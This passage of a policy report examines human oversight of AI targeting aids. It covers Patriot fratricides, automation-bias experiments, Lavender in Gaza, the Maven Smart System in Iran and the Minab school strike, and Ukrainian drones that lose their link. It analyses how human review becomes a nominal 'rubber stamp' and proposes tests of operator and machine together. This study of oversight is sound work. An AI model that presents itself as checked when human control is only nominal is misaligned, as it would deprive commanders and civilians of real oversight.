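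Skills fade when a machine does the work, and supervising a machine often requires more skill than doing the job by hand, because operators have to understand both the task and how the software performs it. Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Hawley points out that such training makes crews as brittle as the software, since neither can handle a case outside the drill. The Army later added situations like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

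### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts think the Patriot is typical. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied in detail the human role in four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue in detail for Bode's view that practice sets the standard for human control, and they argue that practice has lowered it. Operators were left with a role that was both minimal and "impossibly complex". They usually kept the final decision formally but often lacked the time or knowledge to make it. Bode and Watts worry that states' tacit acceptance of this role will undercut any treaty that requires meaningful human control.

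The wording of American law gives their argument some support. Since 1987, it has allowed missile defences to use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Hawley found that similar requirements had little effect on how the Army developed or used such systems. Officials considered the requirements met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

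However, a study of four disasters cannot show how often control is meaningless in routine operation. In the Buk and Tor cases, it is unclear which mode the crews were using. The Patriot's later history also suggests that standards can rise as well as fall. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

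The best reply to Bode and Watts is that people do some of these jobs worse than machines, so a smaller human role can be the right one. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same argument about ships that must defend themselves faster than people can react. Hawley, who is not an enthusiast for automation, agrees that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who intervened too much.

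This reply is convincing when the machine has a proven record at the task and the threat actually leaves no time. Neither condition held in the Tornado case. The Patriot was known to misclassify aircraft, and a crew that trusted it less might have made better use of the minute it had. The reply is even weaker for a ranked list of buildings, because the deadline usually comes from a commander rather than an incoming missile. Finding out whether a larger or smaller human role is better for a given task requires measuring how people and the machine perform it together.

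### Experiments with aircraft and cadets

The largest experiment on a military task used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had finished testing and training.

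People who knew least about AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge is the riskiest amount. That may be right, but half the advice was correct, so a switch wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the switching rate alone doesn't show how well people judged the advice.

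*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the source had been extensively tested, while this information made almost no difference to the public.

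The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that distrust was much more common than over-reliance. This figure looks too high. The researchers counted 229 rejections by cadets in 516 trials. If the advice was correct in about half of those trials, as random assignment implies, the cadets would have rejected almost 90% of the correct advice. The count more likely includes cadets who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

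The lower rate of over-reliance is more believable, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people did in practice, but it applies only partly to trained crews. The cadets answered a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and no lives were at risk. They also differed from the public in more than their training, and the two surveys were three years apart. The experiment also could not detect threats that people missed because the software raised no alert.

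### Studies closer to real work

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) recruited 41 active-duty personnel trained by the US military to look for threats in sonar scans of the seabed, and analysed the results of 36. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four sessions, the first without help and the other three with software that highlighted possible targets. The software missed some targets and flagged some harmless objects, as the real version does.

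With the software, the operators' accuracy held steady as they grew tired, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. This matters because commanders use those confidence ratings to decide what to send against a threat. A log of only correct and incorrect answers would have missed the problem. The results probably carry over well to similar crews, but nobody worked tired without the software, so the study can't show whether the software kept accuracy steady.

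*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which people identified enemies and civilian allies and then heard a robot's advice. The advice was random, and it reduced their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their minds about someone they had identified as a civilian than about an enemy, so a bad recommendation to kill might persuade fewer people than a bad recommendation to hold fire. It is less clear how trained soldiers would react.

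Professionals may be less prone to automation bias when they do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four others. The four had experts do tasks that suited their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. People paid a small sum to judge strangers' chances of reoffending may not bother to check the machine's advice.

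But expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Radiologists read scans for a living, so the result is a warning for intelligence analysts who do similar work with drone footage.

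Experiments on generative AI in military planning have mostly measured the software's output. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which companies' AI tools and military staff worked on the same planning problems. In the second round, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans would have worked; one might, for example, use an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. Breaking Defense notes that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

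Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that in the third round, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human plans. The Air Force had deliberately given its staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and the winning company had carefully prepared the briefing data for its software. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that the human planner is the more reliable half of the pair. The reports don't include how often officers accepted bad plans or rejected good ones, which a commander would need to know before relying on the combination. The medical review adds a plausible concern that fluent, assured language may make people trust generative models too much, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

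### A reviewer who catches three errors in ten

Neither the software's score nor the reviewer's is enough on its own. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 3 of the 10 and rejects 5% of the 90 correct ones.

| | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that pass | 10 | 7 |
| Correct recommendations lost | 0 | 4.5 |
| Total errors | 10 | 11.5 |

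The reviewer has prevented three bad decisions but increased the total number of errors. The total falls only if the errors caught outnumber the correct recommendations rejected, so here the reviewer would have to catch more than 4.5 of the 10 errors, or 45%.

As with the alert threshold, the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. This reviewer is worth having if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than 1.5 times as bad as losing a correct one (4.5 divided by 3). That is probably true for a list of buildings, but on a ship under missile attack, losing a correct recommendation could kill the whole crew. A single accuracy score hides how the errors are weighed against each other, so testers should report the two kinds separately and let whoever is responsible for accepting the risk weigh them.

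More accurate software is harder for a human reviewer to improve on. If 3 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches all three but rejects 5% of the correct ones replaces three errors with almost five. Reviewers also become less likely to catch errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people over-rely more on software that is consistently accurate. A commander therefore can't assume that a reviewer who worked well with one version of the software will work well with a more accurate one.

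The example also shows why override rates can be misleading evidence of human control. This reviewer overrides 7.5% of recommendations, which is close to the software's true error rate of 10%, but only 40% of those overrides are justified.

### A test plan for the pair

A useful test must compare the operator and software working together with each working alone. The plan below is original to this report. Its last column gives the closest requirement in the national and international texts discussed earlier, or in the two passages on automation bias that Kahn and colleagues quote.

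| What testers do | What they count | Nearest published requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Give operators the same cases without the software | Errors and time taken | UK guidance: staff should understand how far AI influences the operator |
| Plant wrong recommendations, some obvious and some subtle | Share that operators catch | Political Declaration: training to mitigate automation bias; UN draft of May 2025: measures to detect it |
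| Include correct recommendations that look odd | Share that operators wrongly reject | None specific |
| Remove some alerts that should have appeared | Threats that operators find unaided | None specific |
| Shorten the time per case and repeat late in a long shift | How both kinds of error change, and whether confidence still matches accuracy | US directive: realistic conditions; REAIM 2026: fatigue as a factor |
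| Log every override | Share of overrides that were justified | REAIM 2026: audit trails |
| Introduce a situation that nobody has drilled | Whether operators notice, and what they do | US directive: realistic conditions |

The published requirements mostly set a goal without saying how to measure it. The demonstration that the US directive requires before fielding comes closest to a proper test of the operator and machine together, but the directive sets no error rate for it and exempts software that only recommends. The Political Declaration and the UN draft both mention over-reliance, but the quoted passages do not mention under-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of people answering questions with AI, cites a review that found under-reliance to be more common. Training operators only to be suspicious could therefore make their decisions worse.

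Testing people without the software is important because they often make the machine's mistakes on their own. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who gave their own answer first had already made the AI's mistake in 26% of the cases where it was wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases when doctors could see it and in 19 of 47 when they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. A tester who looked only at the 29 cases would have blamed the software for many errors the doctors would have made anyway.

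Testers also need to plant many errors. If a reviewer catches 3 of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 11% to 60%. If they catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to 24% to 37%. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, 200 errors require 2,000 recommendations, which would take about 21 hours to review at 38 seconds each. Testers would have to spread the work over several sessions and preferably several officers, whose catch rates will differ.

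Raising the share of errors would save time but could make the test too easy. Operators who find a mistake every few minutes will stay alert, whereas in the field they might see one a week. The radiology experiment suggests a partial solution of beginning with a run of correct recommendations, so that operators have time to become complacent. Testers could also plant occasional errors in routine training after the system enters service, as long as nobody could act on one by accident.

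Testing should happen while engineers can still change the design. Hawley complains that the Pentagon usually leaves serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is rarely money or time to redesign. Few firm rules exist for combining people with automation, so developers have to test prototypes with experienced operators and see what goes wrong.

### Which remedies work

Training has the most support, though the support is indirect. The West Point results are consistent with military education improving judgment about AI, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises research that found teams do better when people understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even if the AI is no more accurate. This fits Hawley's advice to train crews on "tough cases" instead of drills. But even after the Army changed its Patriot training,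 incidents like those of 2003 recurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

Simply warning people does much less. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of light and dark cells with an AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. Participants who were warned misclassified 32% of these patterns, compared with 35% for those who were not. People working without the AI misclassified only 4%. The warning helped more in the second phase, when the error rates were 15% with it and 24% without it. A slide about automation bias in an induction course is therefore unlikely to protect an officer against AI errors during a shift.

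Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations of AI output can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that push users to check the answer independently did better. For the launcher software, this suggests giving the officer the original footage and an easy way to compare it with other intelligence, instead of a sentence explaining the model's confidence.

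Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But the face-matching experiment found no significant difference when the advice was wrong, possibly because there were too few such cases, and people who answered first agreed less often with advice that was right. Because the method takes time, it could suit a planning staff with an hour for each target but not an officer with 38 seconds.

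A forced delay helps only if people know what to do with it. The standby order of 2003 was meant to create such a delay, but it failed because the tactical director could end the delay without realising that the battery would then fire. A better version would have required a separate command to engage.

Independent review by a second person catches more errors but also loses more correct recommendations. Suppose two reviewers like the one in the example work separately, and either can reject a recommendation. On average, 4.9 of the 10 errors pass instead of 7, but the correct recommendations lost rise from 4.5 to about 8.8. These figures assume that the reviewers don't tend to miss the same errors. The second reviewer will add less if the two trained together and look at the same screen, and perhaps very little if the second can see that the first has approved.

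In 2003 the Air Force took over the authority to fire Patriot missiles, which was a strict form of outside review. The Patriots did not fire again in that war, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to stop, because the batteries would often have had too little time to ask for permission.

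## Checking what humans did when AI was used in combat

Outsiders know what the Patriot crews did in 2003 because the Army investigated and Hawley later wrote about the results. Much less is public about what humans did in the wars where AI has helped choose targets. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Project Maven's algorithms is still classified, almost nine years after the algorithms were deployed there. Outsiders have to work out what humans did from the accounts of people who saw only part of it or who have an interest in how it looks.

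### What each kind of source can establish

Testimony from people who did the work is often the only evidence of what a review involved on an ordinary shift. An analyst can report that colleagues stopped opening the files, which wouldn't appear in any policy document. But people who talk to journalists may not be typical, and if they stay anonymous, readers can't tell how many shifts they worked or what they could see. Several witnesses who agree on a specific detail, such as how many seconds a review took, are more convincing than one who says that review was careless.

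Official statements are good evidence of policy, but they rarely include numbers that anyone could check, so they are poor evidence of what happens in practice. They are most believable when they include something awkward for the speaker, such as confirmation that a secret system exists.

Contractors usually describe their products' features accurately, since customers would notice errors, but they have a strong incentive to exaggerate the results. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, said that a system that cuts the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). Critics can use this sales pitch too, because a company that advertises such speed can hardly object when people ask how much thinking is possible in a few seconds.

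Leaked files and court records can be better evidence than any of these, because they were mostly written for colleagues. They still need careful reading, since a leaker chooses which pages to release and an order shows what someone wanted rather than what happened. The most useful document would be a log showing the time of each approval.

Formal inquiries differ in their independence and their access to evidence. An internal investigator can read the logs and question staff, but the institution under investigation decides what to publish. A UN mission is independent but may have to rely on survivors, satellite images and missile fragments.

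### Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender recommended people to attack. His April 2024 report on Lavender relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

As Fortune (2024) summarises their account, the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they had. At one point, it listed as many as 37,000 potential targets. The officers said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet they spent only seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer put the time at 20 seconds and called the role a "rubber stamp", according to The Conversation. Fortune could not verify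 any of this.

The officers presumably meant by the 90% figure that nine in ten of the people on the list were militants. In that case, a list of 37,000 would have included about 3,700 people who were not. The figure probably did not refer to everyone in Gaza, which had more than two million people, because a system that was wrong about one in ten of them would have made over 200,000 mistakes, several times the length of the list.

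What officers reportedly checked is at least as worrying as how long they reportedly spent. Confirming that a target was male would reveal that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man. Fortune writes that the dataset included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to give such people high scores. Spending ten minutes instead of 20 seconds confirming that one of them was male would not have revealed the mistake.

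The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but disputed most other claims about it. According to The Cove, its spokespeople called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it was an autonomous system and dismissed the published figures as "baseless in fact". They also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

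That requirement does not contradict the officers, because a unit can require an independent examination and an officer can still spend only 20 seconds on it, but the denial of the figures does. A sample of logs could support the denial, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. The commentary also argues that the evidence points to a military more interested in speed than in accuracy.

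The military was bound by its own directives and by the law of war, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military but sets no minimum time for doing so. The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". This should not excuse the military from its legal duty, since the military itself chose how many targets to generate.

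Both sides agree that software recommended targets and that people approved them. They disagree about how long the approvals took, how often the software was wrong and what the analysts checked. The Cove argues that an armed force using such recommendations at scale needs a written procedure for human approval, whether its officers take 20 seconds or 200. This is true, but the difference in time matters a great deal to anyone the software has marked by mistake.

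### How quotas and staffing set the review time

Suppose a unit gets 100 nominations in a day. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each can review them all in about 33 minutes. At ten minutes each, the review takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than anyone can do well in a day.

The average time per nomination is the total time officers have for review divided by the number of nominations. The table is based on the assumption that an officer can do six hours of careful review in a shift.

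| Nominations a day | Average time for each with two officers | Officers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 2 |
| 100 | 7 minutes 12 seconds | 3 |
| 340 | 2 minutes 7 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 43 seconds | 28 |

The commander who sets the number of targets and the headquarters that assigns the officers therefore determine the average time available to review each nomination. Two officers with 1,000 nominations will have an average of 43 seconds for each, whether their government requires appropriate judgment, meaningful control or neither.

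Reviewing a list of 37,000 names, the scale reported for Lavender, would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes per name. Ten officers working six hours a day would finish in about three and a half days at the faster pace and more than three months at the slower one. A military that wanted to use the whole list in the first weeks of a war would need far more officers or have to accept a hurried review.

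A quota for approved targets also limits how many nominations the officers can reject. If the software nominates 100 targets and the commander wants 90, the officers can reject only ten. If 20 of the nominations are wrong, the officers must approve at least ten of those, even if they recognise every error and have plenty of time. They could ask for more nominations, but then they would have less time to check each one.

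An average review time leaves some room for judgment, since officers can approve a strike on a column of tanks in the desert in a few seconds and spend half an hour on a block of flats. This is sensible if they give the most time to the targets that put the most civilians at risk. The officers in the Lavender report instead said they checked so briefly because the list was long and most people on it were of low importance, but a bomb endangers a low-ranking militant's neighbours as much as a senior commander's.

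### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Tech Policy Press that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System and that it supported the operations against Iran. Maven speeds up at least some stages of the targeting process that Defense One (2026) describes. In that process, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools, and a lawyer explains the consequences of the various strikes before planners turn the database into a war plan.

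*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that US forces carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the air campaign. That is 500 a day, well above the average of about 340 for the whole campaign. Careful review of that many targets would have taken a lot of staff time, but it was possible. Spending ten minutes on each of 500 targets would take about 83 hours a day, or the work of 14 officers, whom US Central Command could surely have supplied. Its staff may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. The strike rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether careful review happened.

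Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. By April, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was considering models from Google, xAI and OpenAI as replacements. It is much less clear what a language model contributed to any particular strike. Summarising a report for an analyst is a smaller role than ranking targets, and DefenseScoop pointed out that Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, did not identify the systems his staff had used.

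Cooper was firmer about the human role. He said in a March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when. He told a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. There is no evidence that either statement is false, but both would be true even if an officer approved the target list without reading it. Cooper also said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, which raises the question of whether the time saved went into checking targets or finding more of them.

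It is also unclear which rule Cooper meant. Defense One writes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Directive 3000.09 has no such requirement and doesn't cover software that only makes recommendations, so the main public rules were the department's broad ethical principles. Any more specific rule is probably in classified orders or internal procedures, so outsiders can't compare it with what the staff did.

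### The inquiries into the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It reportedly killed more than 120 children, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). Iranian state media put the total death toll at 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Naharnet, 2026).

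A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission wrote that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. The mission tried to meet American officials but got no response.

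The mission's finding is about the failure to check, which would be a violation whether a person or a program had proposed the target. Lotz's account of the finding does not mention AI.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper came close to an admission in May, when he told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The Pentagon began its own investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress were calling for the findings to be released (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted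 Minab Strike* (2026).

The claims about AI come from unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes relays their account. They alleged that military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and that Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence partly to staff cuts. These remain allegations, though they come from people who apparently had access to the evidence.

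David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise, but this was his personal assessment. It also leaves open the more important question of what that human knew.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the original mistake was an out-of-date record, and armed forces made such mistakes long before AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers misidentified the building and databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In Minab, Maven may have added speed and an appearance of authority. EconoTimes reports that Maven cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Someone who had spent those hours on the list might have looked at a recent photograph and noticed a playground, or might have copied the old label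 without checking it.

The number of people involved offers less protection than it seems to, because the weapons specialist, the lawyer and the planner all work from what the intelligence staff have recorded. If the record wrongly lists the building as a barracks, each can do their job properly and still approve the strike. The decision map for the launcher software therefore needs another row for a system like Maven, naming the person who keeps the target database current and the person who must check an entry's age before an attack.

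Central Command has since changed its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. Staff must do more to refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. But officials say that Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so its warnings help only if someone is responsible for acting on them.

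An earlier strike suggests that the public may have to wait a long time for answers. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, Shabibi reports, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, an olive-press worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

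Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. In Shabibi's account, the software detected a vehicle and the commander treated it as a threat. But without the detection, the commander might never have considered the vehicle.

### Drones in Ukraine that lose their link

Many of the drones that both sides use in Ukraine carry explosives and are flown by an operator over a live video link. Jamming can cut the link, and so can hills or buildings as the drone descends towards its target. Developers have therefore added software that follows an object in the camera's view. The operator picks out a vehicle and locks the software onto it, and the drone can then fly the last stretch by itself.

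In this use, the person decides to attack and the machine carries out the attack. The drone would therefore be semi-autonomous under the American definitions, but most versions of meaningful human control would require it to break off the attack when the link failed. The law of war applies to Ukraine, but neither of these standards binds it. The 2026 REAIM text, which Ukraine endorsed, lets each state decide what role humans play.

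Operators usually lose control only briefly. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds. During that time, a civilian could walk up to the vehicle, its crew could try to surrender, or the software could switch to a similar object nearby. These risks are fairly small on an empty road at the front, but they would be much greater in a town or if the drone flew several kilometres after losing contact.

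A drone whose software may look for a new target when it loses the first would count as autonomous. Neither side publishes how many attacks its drones complete without a link to an operator, or how often they hit something other than the chosen target.

Video from drones is usually the best evidence of what an operator saw, but units tend to publish their successes. The recording on the operator's screen also stops when the link fails, which is when the software takes over. Unless a second drone is filming, there may be no video of the part of the attack that an investigator most needs to see. Official material is of limited help. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* explains why the country invests in AI to process information quickly at each stage of an attack, but it doesn't record what operators do.

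In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In both the Minab strike and Ukrainian drone attacks, people choose a target and a machine does the rest, so a great deal depends on the choice. But the drone operator sees the vehicle moments before locking on, whereas the staff who approved the school as a target apparently relied on an old database entry. The drone operator may therefore have better evidence for the decision, even though the drone has more autonomy in its final seconds.

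### Whether AI support protects civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that it will make attacks more accurate and so reduce casualties. Software can compare more images than any staff could, and it doesn't get tired. The changes to Maven after Minab are a good example, because a program that detects children's drawings on a wall or a new playground could stop a strike that a hurried officer would approve.

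Critics reply that speed leads to more strikes and weaker review. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that officers value Maven's speed as a combat advantage, while observers worry that it raises the risk of choosing the wrong sites. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf adds that armed forces chain several algorithms together, so one algorithm's errors feed into the next. If five algorithms in a chain are each right 95% of the time and nobody corrects errors between steps, the final result is right only about 77% of the time.

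The argument about weaker review is Bode's point about nominal human control, which Bode's team also made to the UN in AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*. It is a sound warning that human control can become nominal, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Both sides can be right, because total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm from each. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes and hits the wrong target in 10% of them. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 5% but allows 300 strikes. Its wrong strikes rise from 10 to 15. Halving the error rate reduces the number of wrong strikes only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

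Somalia is one of the few places with figures from before and after the military began using AI. The military introduced Maven's software there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts from Shabibi's investigation. The table shows these counts and adds the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
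| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. The higher toll per strike is weak evidence. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to just over 31 in 153, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

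Even the rise in strikes may have had little to do with AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. This would probably have increased attacks and civilian deaths even without new software. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. She reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a weaker claim than that Maven increased it.

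The claim about speed has the best support of the competing claims, because the officials and companies involved make it themselves. AI may not account for all the extra strikes, however, since governments also decide how intensely to fight. The claim that human review was superficial relies mainly on accounts from the Israeli officers and Bloomberg's sources, which are consistent with experiments on automation bias. The claim that AI has already protected civilians in these wars has the least public evidence, although the armed forces that make it hold records that could prove it.

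| Data that would help | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| For each strike, whether AI contributed and at which step | Whether strikes with AI harm more or fewer civilians than similar strikes without it |
| Civilian harm, assessed by people outside the unit | Whether harm per strike is really falling |
| The rules of engagement in force at the time | Whether a change came from the software or from a political decision |
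| Targets that staff would have had time to find without AI | How many strikes the software added |
| Review time, evidence opened and rejections for each nomination | Whether people were judging the recommendations or just passing them |

The fourth item is the hardest to obtain, because nobody can observe the war that would have happened without the software. More strikes might shorten a war, or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. But an armed force could answer part of the question without revealing secrets. It could draw 200 approved targets at random, half nominated by software and half by staff, and remove anything that showed who or what had nominated each one. A separate team with no quota and no deadline could then review them, and the force could publish the error rate for each group.

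## Checking whether the rules hold under pressure to field AI faster

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomy in weapons, and in 2026 its leaders decided that the armed forces were adopting AI too slowly. Seven weeks after the defense secretary ordered them to speed up, the country was at war with Iran. That makes 2026 a good test of whether a framework still holds when leaders' priorities change, which matters because rules add little if they hold only under leaders who would be cautious anyway.

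### The January memo

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), using the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The department is to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth wrote that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

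Under a heading on clarifying "Responsible AI", which reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. His memo uses "responsible" to describe the product and the contract, whereas the department's 2020 ethical principles used it to describe personnel, who were to exercise appropriate judgment and care.

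The memo does not repeal the 2020 principles, but it instructs the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI guidance with the memo, so the principles apply only where they are consistent with it. The principles call for "explicit, well-defined uses", for example, while Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. These can coexist, because a commander can still limit a unit to the uses that testers have approved even if the contract permits any lawful use, but the commander can no longer rely on the contract to set that limit.

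The memo also has the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". It lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive any part of it. The directive's own waiver covers only the senior review, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised even that. Michael is also one of the officials who review an autonomous weapon's design, so he would be responsible both for reviewing weapons and for removing barriers such as reviews.

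Nothing public suggests that the board has waived any part of Directive 3000.09, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a general order doesn't override specific rules on weapons. But if the board did waive part of the directive, Congress might not find out. The duty to report waivers within 30 days, as summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, applies to waivers issued under the directive, and officials could claim that the board had acted under the January memo instead.

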